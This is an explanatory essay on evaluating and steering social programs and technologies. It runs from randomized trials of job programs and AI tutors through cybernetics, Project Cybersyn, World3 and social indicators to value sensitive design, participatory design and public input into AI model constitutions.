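An effect can also be real for participants and still add nothing overall. In France, the government paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been unemployed for at least six months. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) tested the program in 235 local areas with about 57,000 job seekers. They used a two-stage design:

1. A lottery assigned each area a share of eligible job seekers to receive the offer, either 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.
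2. Within each area, a second lottery picked the people.

Let $\bar{Y}(d,s)$ be the average outcome for people with treatment status $d$ in areas where a share $s$ receive the offer. An ordinary trial measures only $\bar{Y}(1,s)-\bar{Y}(0,s)$. The areas without the program make it possible to measure the spillover, $\bar{Y}(0,s)-\bar{Y}(0,0)$, and the total effect on an area:

$$s\,\bar{Y}(1,s)+(1-s)\,\bar{Y}(0,s)-\bar{Y}(0,0)$$

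Suppose 20 percent of job seekers find stable work in areas without the program. In areas where half of job seekers receive help, 22 percent of those helped and 18 percent of the rest find stable work. An ordinary trial, which compares these two groups, would report a gain of four percentage points, although the share of all job seekers who find stable work is still 20 percent.

The French results followed this pattern to a worrying degree. After eight months, job seekers offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those in the same area who weren't. But the job seekers who weren't offered help did worse than those in areas without the program, especially where the labor market was weak. The advantage for those offered help also faded later, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the program had very little net benefit.

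Spillovers can also be beneficial. In Kenya, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found that treating pupils for worms reduced infections among their untreated classmates, so a trial that compared pupils within a school would have understated the benefit. Measuring either kind of spillover requires many separate areas, and even the 235 areas in France gave fairly imprecise estimates of displacement.

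### Deaton's objections

By 2019, randomized trials had become the leading method in development economics, and that year Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won a Nobel prize for their work with them. Angus Deaton, who had won the prize four years earlier, thought economists trusted trials too much. He and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright pointed out that randomization balances groups only on average, so a single small trial can still be far off if the groups happen to differ. A program can also harm some people even if its average effect is good. And researchers can apply a result from one place to another only if they understand why the program worked.

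Trials had shown that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores. But when Tessa Bold and her colleagues randomly assigned schools in Kenya to have such a program run by a charity or by the government, scores rose only where the charity ran it.

Experimenters reply that every method has to deal with differences between places, and that nonexperimental studies also face selection bias. They address those differences by repeating trials across places. Banerjee, Duflo and others tested a package of livestock, training and cash support with over 10,000 poor households in six countries. On average, the households were still better off a year after the program ended, but the program largely failed in Honduras, where many of the chickens had died.

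The experimenters are right that a trial gives better evidence about its own setting than most other methods do. Deaton's point that results may not transfer to other settings matters more in practice for a technology like AI, because schools, teachers and software differ so much that "AI tutoring" is hardly a single treatment.

### Trials of AI tutors

Four trials reported in 2026 had very different results. Education researchers measure gains in standard deviations so they can compare scores from different tests. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

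Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Teachers in half of the classrooms used the company's AI tutor in two lessons a week for eight weeks. They planned the lessons, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more, and the estimates imply a gain of only about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below average. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

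In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Within each school, they randomly chose grades whose weaker students would practice mathematics on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, about what earlier studies suggest the same practice would achieve without AI. The typical student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which she made a mistake.

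In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan stressed a higher figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of participating for a full year. That figure is useful for judging the practice, but a school district deciding whether to buy the software should expect something closer to the lower one. Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI, because control students had neither the AI nor Khan Academy. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* comes closer, with an experiment in which more than 6,000 students in the same district used practice software either with or without AI. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly.

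In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an AI assistant for their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that only about 15 percent of those students ever used the assistant. If it affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student close to the bottom of the class. Access might have changed how instructors or students who didn't use it behaved, but with only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or grading are at least as plausible an explanation.

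Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and simulated business clients. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' control over the design, but the trial cannot confirm this because no class received a centrally designed tool for comparison. They also lacked the data to tell which designs worked best.

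The trials with good usage data differ most clearly in how much students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around the tutor, 69 percent of students used it for at least 12 hours. In Tennessee and Maryland, students mostly had to seek help themselves, and most didn't. Without randomization, it is hard to separate the effect of using a tutor from the effect of motivation. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a nonrandomized study in Arizona, where students who solved more problems with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher. Those students might have been more motivated to begin with.

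### From programmers' output to the economy

Programmers have taken up AI faster than most workers, and they leave detailed records of what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The monthly average per active developer rose from 21 pull requests in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

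Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after, while allowing for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use reached in April 2026. The company had made pull requests a target, so they may be a distorted measure of output, as Campbell's law predicts. But the typical request had grown from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

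The extra work moved to the reviewers, who each handled twice as many requests. People reviewed 68 percent of requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterward, which is reassuring about sudden failures but gives little evidence about defects that take longer to appear.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effects of AI coding tools on software releases and app use as well as on coding activity. Using data on more than 100,000 people, they matched developers who adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and software releases by only 30 percent. New apps became more common in most of the app stores they studied, but total use of new apps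 in their first three months did not rise in any store.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. People still have to review code, decide what to release and find customers, and more code is a poor substitute for that work. A simplified version of their model, with their estimate of how poorly one replaces the other and equal weights for code $X$ and human effort $H$, is

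$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, raising code by 180 percent increases output by about 24 percent, and even unlimited code would increase it by only 26 percent. This estimate applies to the tools of 2022 to 2026. Better AI could raise this limit by taking over more of the later steps.

App stores also have the problem that Crépon and colleagues found in French labor markets. If a developer with AI wins users from a developer without it, a trial comparing the two will count the transfer as a gain, and will count it twice, once as the winner's gain and once as the loser's loss. A two-stage trial could detect this for a local service, such as tax advice, by varying the share of firms with AI from town to town. But software companies sell worldwide, so economists have no separate market to leave untreated.

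## Cybernetics, system dynamics and social indicators

An experiment needs a comparison group that the program doesn't affect, and a program that steers a whole society leaves no such group. Cybernetics offered an alternative, which was to monitor a few indicators and make corrections in response. From the 1950s to the 1970s, engineers and social scientists tried this on factories, cities, national economies and the entire world. Of the precedents, these attempts are the closest in ambition to society-level AI alignment, and they were the least successful.

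### Feedback and requisite variety

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a chosen setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response works against the error. The thermostat responds the same way whether a frosty night or an open window caused the cold. During the Second World War the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, and he and his colleagues came to believe that machines and living things regulate themselves by the same principle.

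Heating is no use in a heat wave, however. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned this kind of limit into the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. A building shows how it works:

| Weather | Heat the room | Do nothing | Cool the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Cold | Freezing |
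| Mild | Hot | Comfortable | Cold |
| Hot | Stifling | Hot | Comfortable |

With all three responses, the room can always be comfortable. Without cooling, it will be hot in hot weather whatever the thermostat does. With only one response, the room ends up in three different states, one for each kind of weather. In general, the number of different results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the rule in logarithms, which turn the division into subtraction:

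$$V(E)\ge V(D)-V(R)-K$$

$V(E)$ is the variety of results, $V(D)$ the variety of disturbances and $V(R)$ the variety of responses. $K$ is the variety that passive protection, such as thick walls, absorbs before the controller has to act. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connected the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much error a correction channel can remove.

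A national economy faces far more kinds of disturbance than a ministry has responses, so by Ashby's law the ministry has to leave most problems to people closer to those problems. But Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" that applies only in some situations. The law assumes that the same response to two disturbances produces two different results. The same cash payment can help a family that has lost its income to a flood, an illness or a factory closure, so a government can sometimes manage with fewer responses than the law suggests.

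### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and set out to make the country socialist by democratic means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the largest mining companies and 68 other firms, and it was struggling to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, Corfo, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) tells the history of Project Cybersyn, the system they designed.

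Beer based it on his viable system model, which he had drawn from the human nervous system. He thought that every organization able to survive has the same five parts. In a state company they would be:

1. The plants, which run themselves as far as possible.
2. A channel that carries information between the plants and up to management.
3. An operations director, who keeps the plants working together from day to day.
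4. A planning group, which prepares for the future.
5. The chief executive, who sets the company's overall direction.

The pattern repeats at every scale, so a company is in effect a plant within its industry, and the industry is a plant within the national economy. This was Beer's answer to Ashby's law, because plants would deal with most disturbances themselves and only the problems they failed to solve would reach anyone higher up.

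Engineers visited factories and picked about five important figures to track at each, such as energy or raw materials used. They also counted absent workers as a measure of "social unease". Each company was to send its figures daily by telex, a network of machines that exchange typed messages, to a single mainframe computer in Santiago. A program called Cyberstride then discarded any figure within its normal range. For the rest, it estimated whether the change was a one-time anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. The company's manager would get an alert and a fixed time to solve the problem. If he failed, the alert would go to the committee for his industry, and then to Corfo's senior management.

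The alerts did not work this way in practice. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the figures each afternoon and sent the results straight to Corfo without notifying the managers. The team also had trouble getting managers to send data every day.

The telex network proved its value in October 1972, when a strike that began with 40,000 truckers threatened to paralyze the country. Flores set up an emergency center where officials followed some 2,000 messages a day about shortages, blocked roads and available trucks. A Corfo official recalled that the network let the government coordinate about 200 trucks with loyal drivers against the strike. The government survived, though Allende had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet. Afterward Corfo used the network to write a daily report on production and transport from data a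 few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months to arrive.

By May 1973 about 27 percent of the nationalized companies, which earned half of the sector's revenue, were connected to Cybersyn to some degree. But the telex network was the only component the government used regularly. The economic simulator remained an experiment. The operations room, with seven chairs facing screens on the walls, was a prototype that never went into service. Beer's team had planned simpler versions of the room for factory workers, but most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed. Beer also wanted to put meters in homes so that people could signal approval or disapproval of televised political speeches, but the government never installed them.

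The military overthrew Allende on September 11, 1973, ending Cybersyn, and later dismantled its operations room. Nobody can know how well the finished system would have worked, but its limits were already clear. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, Flores concluded after the October strike that the system could not deal with inflation, hoarding, falling copper prices or the lack of foreign credit. The United States had helped cause the credit shortage by cutting off loans. When truckers struck again in August 1973, officials could see which roads were open but could not stop people from attacking the trucks. In Ashby's terms, the government had learned more about its disturbances without gaining new responses to them.

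The project was also struggling to achieve its wider aim, a revolution in management. In April 1973, an engineer who modeled textile factories wrote to Beer that he had not met one manager who was really motivated by this aim. Managers accepted the project's tools because these made traditional management more efficient. Beer had feared something like this, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both asked him to build similar systems.

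### Glushkov's Soviet network

In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a much larger system, a network with one center in Moscow, up to 200 regional centers and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. It would collect the information that planners needed, calculate better plans and perhaps replace cash with electronic payments. Benjamin Peters's *The Soviet InterNyet* (CIRSD) describes how Glushkov went to the Kremlin on October 1, 1970, to ask the country's leaders to fund it.

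Soviet leaders refused to fund the full computer network that Viktor Glushkov had proposed. It was to be placed under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry's power. By Glushkov's account, Garbuzov suggested starting with something simpler and praised a poultry farm where computers controlled the lights and music to make hens lay more eggs. In 1971 the Communist Party endorsed only local management systems. The armed forces had blocked an earlier proposal in 1959 because they did not want to share their computers with civilian planners.

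Peters attributes the Soviet failure to build a national computer network to rivalry within the state, not to backward technology or excessive central control. He told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon that the state consisted of competing fiefdoms, and that "mutinous ministries" could resist any reform that threatened them. In the introduction to *How Not to Network a Nation*, published in e-flux, he writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." The American government paid for ARPANET, which researchers built together.

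In *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of the book, Graham (2017) agrees that rivalry killed the project but doubts that the Soviet Union could have avoided it. He argues that people who cannot compete for money use their institutions to compete for influence, and that capitalist economies can survive such rivalry because they need less cooperation between institutions. If Peters is right, a better-managed Soviet government might have built the network, but if Graham is right, no Soviet government could have secured the cooperation the plan required.

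Soviet management systems also had technical defects. A declassified CIA report found that after two decades fewer than 10 percent of Soviet enterprises had computerized management systems, and that most of these did little more than accounting. The computers were slow, unreliable and scarce. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation* notes that some factories and regions did benefit from computerized planning. But even excellent computers would have relied on reports from managers, who routinely hid spare capacity to keep their production targets low. A faster network would not have removed their incentive to hide it, which is the private information problem that came out of the socialist calculation debate.

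### Stocks, flows and delays

Beer's economic simulator used software from Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Forrester had founded system dynamics, a method for simulating how feedback changes a system over time. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of homes in a town. Flows add to it or reduce it, and delays separate a decision from its effect. If a home takes two years to build,

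$$H_{t+1}=H_t+B_{t-1}-D_t$$

where $H_t$ is the number of homes in year $t$, $B_{t-1}$ is the number that builders started the year before, and $D_t$ is the number demolished during the year.

Suppose a town has 800 homes, needs 1,000 and demolishes none. Each year officials order as many homes as the town lacks, ignoring those already under construction. They order 200 in the first year and, since none are finished, another 200 in the second. In the third year the town has 1,000 homes and they stop ordering, but the second order is still being built and brings the total to 1,200. The officials responded sensibly to the number of finished homes but overshot because that number reflected decisions from two years earlier.

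In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Forrester simulated a city over 250 years, drawing largely on conversations with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, and people Collins knew. In the model, building cheap housing made a declining city worse, because it attracted more poor people than there were jobs and used land that businesses needed. Demolishing 5 percent of the slum housing each year and encouraging industry revived the city. Critics pointed out that Forrester had not fitted the model to any actual city. The model also had no suburbs and stopped counting people who moved away, so a policy could look successful by pushing poor people out.

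### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, scientists and officials worried about the world's long-term problems, asked Forrester for help. *World Dynamics* (1971) described the resulting model, in which population, capital, farming, natural resources and pollution affected each other. Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows then led a team that built a more detailed version, World3. Their book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), sold millions of copies.

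In World3's standard run, industry grows until it has used up so much of the world's resources that extracting the rest takes most of its capital. Industrial output and food production then fall, and population follows during the 21st century. With double the initial resources, growth lasts longer and pollution causes the collapse instead. Delays make both collapses worse, since people keep having children and building factories after the damage has begun. The model produces a stable world only with both better technology and limits on population and industrial growth.

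Nordhaus, who later built the DICE climate model, attacked Forrester's model in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement without Data". He complained that none of the model's relationships came from data or empirical studies. Forrester had also left out technological progress and the way rising prices lead people to replace scarce materials. Adding these could turn collapse into continued growth in the model. Researchers at the University of Sussex similarly found that modest but steady technical improvement could postpone the collapse in World3 indefinitely.

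Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the model by testing its relationships one at a time. The model's birth rate depended on food, crowding, pollution and living standards together, so a chart of births against income alone could not refute the model. Forrester had long argued that leaving out a relationship for lack of data amounts to assuming its effect is zero, which may be the one value known to be wrong. The reply dealt with some of Nordhaus's specific objections, but it gave readers no reason to trust the curves Forrester had drawn, on which the results depended heavily.

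In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared World3's scenarios with historical data and found a close match with two of them, one with pollution problems and larger resources and one with rapid technological progress. In both, growth stops within decades, but only the first ends in a severe collapse. In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. Their version still overshoots and declines, with somewhat later and higher peaks. These results show that the model can reproduce half a century of growth. They provide little evidence about the collapse, because the scenarios resemble each other until about now, and a model can fit a rising curve while being wrong about when or whether the curve will turn down.

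A related model influenced China's population policy. In 1978 Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, learned in Europe that engineers inspired by *The Limits to Growth* were applying control theory to population. He calculated that China could have over 4 billion people within a century if women kept having three children each. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that his projections helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy in 1980. Other scholars think the leaders were already moving toward it. Fertility had fallen by about half during the 1970s, before the policy began. Officials enforced the policy with compulsory abortions and sterilizations. Song's model had a target and a measure, and the government was able to act on it, but the model did not include the harm done by the birth controls.

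### The social indicators movement

American social scientists had the more modest aim of measuring society and leaving the steering to elected politicians. In the early 1960s NASA asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to study the space program's effects on society. Raymond Bauer, who led the work, found that nobody had good enough statistics to detect them. His book *Social Indicators* (1966) gave the movement its name. In one chapter, Albert Biderman found relevant statistics for only about 60 percent of the goals that a presidential commission had set for the country in 1960.

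In 1967, Senator Walter Mondale introduced a bill to create a Council of Social Advisers, modeled on the Council of Economic Advisers. The council would help the president report each year on the nation's social condition. The Senate passed versions of the bill in 1970 and 1972, but the House never did.

Meanwhile the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had tried to write such a report. *Toward a Social Report* came out in January 1969, days before President Johnson left office. The economist Mancur Olson, who directed much of the work, wanted statistics that directly measured whether people were better off, such as levels of health and crime rather than numbers of doctors and police officers. For health, the report estimated how many years people could expect to live outside institutions and free of illness that kept them in bed. For education, it had plenty of figures on schools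 and spending but very little on what children had learned. It had even less data for its chapter on participation and alienation.

The US government published three large volumes of social statistics between 1973 and 1980, mostly charts with little interpretation. A Washington center run by the Social Science Research Council coordinated research from 1972 until it closed in 1983, after the Reagan administration had cut funding for social science. The cuts explain the timing, but the social indicators movement had already lost much of its support in government, partly because it had promised more than indicators could do. The sociologists Eleanor Sheldon and Howard Freeman had warned in 1970 that indicators could not choose a society's goals or evaluate its programs. A fall in the crime rate or in the number of poor people, for example, does not show whether a program caused it.

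### Why GDP gained authority

Gross domestic product, or GDP, adds up the value of everything an economy produces for final use. It grew out of the national income estimates that the economist Simon Kuznets gave the Senate in 1934, which showed that income had fallen by about half in three years. Kuznets warned that such a figure could not measure a nation's welfare, but officials still found it useful. In 1942, Kuznets and Robert Nathan used national accounts to show that the military's production plans exceeded what the economy could deliver, and the planners scaled them back.

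Economists also had a theory, from John Maynard Keynes, of how government spending and taxes would change total output. Congress created the Council of Economic Advisers in 1946 to advise the president on such policies. Mondale modeled his proposed Council of Social Advisers on it, but social scientists had no comparable theory for predicting which taxes, laws or programs would reduce a problem such as alienation.

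Prices also give economists a common unit for adding haircuts to tractors, and economists can check the total by measuring spending, income and output separately. A general social report has to compare a longer life with a safer street, and no market supplies the weights. Using prices as the weights in GDP avoids that argument, but it leaves out unpaid housework and counts a rich person's purchases for more than a poor person's needs. GDP gained its authority because it was useful to treasuries and central banks, not because it was a more valid measure of how well people live.

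Several individual social indicators gained authority in the same way. The official poverty line helps determine who can get certain benefits. Under a 1970 law, high unemployment in a state can automatically extend how long people there receive unemployment payments, and the extension ends when unemployment falls. This is negative feedback, much like a thermostat's, and it works because Congress tied one measure to one suitable response.

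## Value sensitive design and participatory design

In the 1950s Norbert Wiener argued that technology could help create a more just society, but only if people controlled it instead of worshiping their own gadgets. Social indicators show harm after a technology is in use. Two groups of designers tried to act earlier, by considering people's values while building it. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues developed from the 1990s, gives designers a procedure for finding out which values a system affects. Participatory design, which began in Scandinavian trade unions in the early 1970s, lets the people who will use a system help design it.

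### How informed consent became a browser feature

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as whatever people consider important in life, including both privacy and morning tea. Designers using their method carry out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom a technology affects and what the relevant values mean. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys and experiments to learn how people experience the technology. In the technical investigation, they examine how its features help or hinder those values, and design features that support them better.

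An early project dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store through a visitor's browser, often to recognize her later. Some come from third parties, such as advertisers, who can follow her from site to site. In 2000 most American sites that collected personal information neither told users nor asked for their consent, although 88 percent of users in a poll wanted sites to ask. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others tried to build informed consent into the browser:

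1. **Define the value.** They started from the ethical rules for research on human subjects and derived five criteria. Users must receive accurate information about likely harms and benefits, understand it, be free from pressure, be capable of deciding, and have a clear chance to accept, decline or later withdraw.
2. **Check existing technology.** They compared five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer with the criteria. By 1999 users could see and refuse cookies more easily, but neither browser explained what harm or benefit a cookie might bring. Both still accepted every cookie by default, so a novice "agreed" to something she had never heard of.
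3. **Turn the failures into requirements.** A better browser had to show cookies as they arrived, explain them, and let the user act at once.
4. **Build it.** In a modified version of the Mozilla browser, a sidebar listed each new cookie, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Clicking on one opened the controls for it.
5. **Test and revise.** Trials led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and answer by rote.

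Friedman and Felten correctly worked out what consent requires, but their method gave websites no reason to provide it. EU privacy law requires websites to ask before storing most cookies, and companies responded with pop-ups. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the pop-ups on 680 websites popular in Britain and found that only 11.8 percent met minimal legal requirements. In an experiment, removing the option to refuse from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people set their choices once, in the browser, where Friedman and Felten had put the controls a quarter of a century earlier.

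### Whose values count

Friedman and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects anyway. Designers of medical records software, for instance, often thought about doctors and insurers but forgot patients. In another project, researchers gave office workers a large screen showing a live view of a public plaza. They also surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza, whom an ordinary user test would have left out, and found that more women than men were worried about cameras in public places.

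Designers who have identified everyone with a stake must still decide what to do when those people disagree. The designers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a metropolitan area will grow over 20 years or more, had to deal with people who wanted walkable neighborhoods, space for businesses, short commutes or less government. The team committed itself to accountability, democracy and freedom from bias, and left the other values to users. Each user could judge a plan by the indicators she cared about, such as rural land lost each year. This choice shaped the software, which needed a much finer map to model walking than to model driving.

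The team tested UrbanSim by starting it with 1980 data from Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and comparing its forecast of where jobs would be in 1994 with where they actually were. The correlation was 0.917, though some of that must be because many workplaces don't move. The test also didn't measure anything about democracy, such as whether planners who used the model made fairer decisions or listened to more people.

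Leaving conflicts to the users made sense for UrbanSim because cities have elected officials who can resolve them. A government agency that links several databases has to settle some conflicts before it switches the system on. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, give the example of combining transport and pollution data to support a low-emission zone, which may expose some groups to more surveillance than others. They argue that value sensitive design has no principle for deciding when a value becomes binding and no systematic way to resolve conflicts. They also object that it relies on what stakeholders endorse, which cannot show why one value should prevail over another. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* adds that the method has trouble telling a defensible ethical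 value from a mere preference.

Defenders can answer that nobody promised an ethical theory, and van de Wal and colleagues see its absence as a limit of the method's scope rather than a defect. Designers also have at least one rule for conflicts, called value dams and flows. They drop any feature that even a small group strongly opposes, then favor features that many people want. This protects minorities, but it gives a trivial objection the same weight as a serious one if people feel it strongly. It can also leave no option. If employees strongly oppose a monitoring tool and managers strongly oppose working without one, the rule excludes both designs, and in practice the managers will decide.

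In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (2021), leading practitioners Friedman, Harbers and colleagues concede that the approach had "not directly addressed the issue of power". Many projects had assumed that the organization's policies or the law would support doing the right thing.

### The Norwegian metalworkers

Participatory design started from the assumption that employers and workers want different things from computers. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the country's largest, resolved to study the new technology from its members' point of view. It worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard from 1971 to 1973. In *The Trade Unions* (1975), Nygaard and Terje Bergo call this the first major research project in Norway that a union had run without employers.

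The project produced textbooks, training programs and, most importantly, technology agreements with employers. *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*, a newspaper report of a talk Nygaard gave in New Zealand in 1980, lists the agreements' main provisions. Employees had a right to be informed about new systems, to be retrained, and to take part in developing the systems.

Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 put similar rights into law. It required employers to keep workers informed about the systems used to plan and carry out their work, and it emphasized training and participation in design. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) credits the provision to earlier joint projects by the national federations of unions and employers, while teaching slides from the University of Oslo (2022) trace it to Nygaard's work with the unions. Workers who objected to a new system could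 now cite a statute, and often a contract as well. Sweden had passed its Codetermination Act in 1976. The tradition survives in Norway, where the engineers' union NITO's main agreement with employers for 2026 to 2029 still contains a chapter on technology in the individual enterprise.

### UTOPIA

Unions found that the right to negotiate helped less when every system on the market had been built to replace skilled work. The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, tried to design a better system for newspaper printers at a time when computers were threatening to wipe out their trade in the United States and Britain. According to *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), about fifteen people took part, including computer scientists and representatives of unions with some 120,000 members in the Nordic countries. Most of the money came from two Swedish public bodies, one of which was funded by a payroll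 tax on employers.

The researchers first described page layout in formal diagrams, but the printers found these too abstract. So the researchers built a mock newspaper office, with wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and screens drawn on paper. There the printers could lay out pages as they would at work, and show what they needed without putting their skills into words.

A state-owned company, Liber, built a pilot system based mainly on the resulting specification. The project's researchers recall in *Co-operative Design* that the newspaper *Aftonbladet* used the pilot. Bjerknes and Bratteteig report that Liber ran short of money before it could finish a commercial version, so the product never went into regular use. However, unions used the specifications in bargaining as a list of what to demand from any new system.

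Lundin cites a 1990 observation that Swedish printers had kept their occupations considerably more than printers in English-speaking countries had. UTOPIA may have helped, but Sweden also had stronger unions and different laws, and nobody had set up a comparison that could separate these causes.

Relying on union power also left out some workers' interests. The typists who keyed in journalists' articles, most of them women, stood to gain from the new technology, which could have let them take over some of the printers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of the typists' interests in the agreements the project approved, and concluded that the project had supported printers at the expense of women and unskilled men. They judged that user participation in general had done little for democracy at work, even where it gave some workers more control over their own jobs.

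### Public input into AI models

AI developers adopted participatory methods without the backing of unions or labor law. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population, to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticize and compare its own answers.

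Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and added their own, for a total of 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The software sorted people into two groups by how they voted, and the organizers kept statements that both groups supported. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's version. The public put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

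Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. This is more evidence than most participatory projects have produced, because the other model provides a comparison without the public's input.

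The organizers avoided conflicts between the groups, rather than settling them, by leaving out statements that divided them. These included one that AI should put the needs of marginalized communities first and another that favored individual liberty over collective welfare. Anthropic also kept control over how the results were used. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that its staff had written with comments from outside experts.

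OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI alone decided which of the resulting suggestions to adopt. It accepted some but, defensibly, rejected one that would have allowed more tailored political content, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

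Public authorities have more formal power over AI companies, but participants in their consultations may not share that power. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the text, and the companies that make the models had their own workshops.

Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that participation without power is extraction. A person who solves a puzzle to prove that she is human may be labeling images for a company without pay or credit. A consultation can be similar if the company takes people's knowledge, gains a reputation for listening, and owes them nothing afterward. *News from Nowhere* applies this criticism to the older tradition as well, counting its mock-ups and questionnaires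 among the "extractive objects and devices" of participation.

The charge fits UTOPIA less well, because the printers' unions kept the specifications and used them against employers. Consultation can still be useful, because a less biased model is better for the people who use it, whoever made the final decision. But a company that asks 1,000 people for advice keeps control and can stop asking whenever it likes.

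American video game performers had more leverage. In July 2025, after striking for nearly a year, they ratified a contract that requires employers to get their consent before making digital replicas of them with AI. They won this because the studios still needed them. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, AI will erode this kind of power.

### Missing measures of success

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviewed 219 papers from 1996 to 2016 and found only 17 projects that had developed a technology using all three investigations. Only four of those 17 reported going back and forth between the investigations, which is supposed to be the core of the method. Seven recognized that values might conflict, but only one had a structured and repeatable way of handling conflicts. Winkler and Spiekermann checked whether designers had followed the method.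 They did not assess whether the finished technology had served anyone's values, and they called for evaluations of long-term effects. According to van de Wal and colleagues, a later review by Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) covered almost three decades and found that the technical investigations still varied widely in practice.

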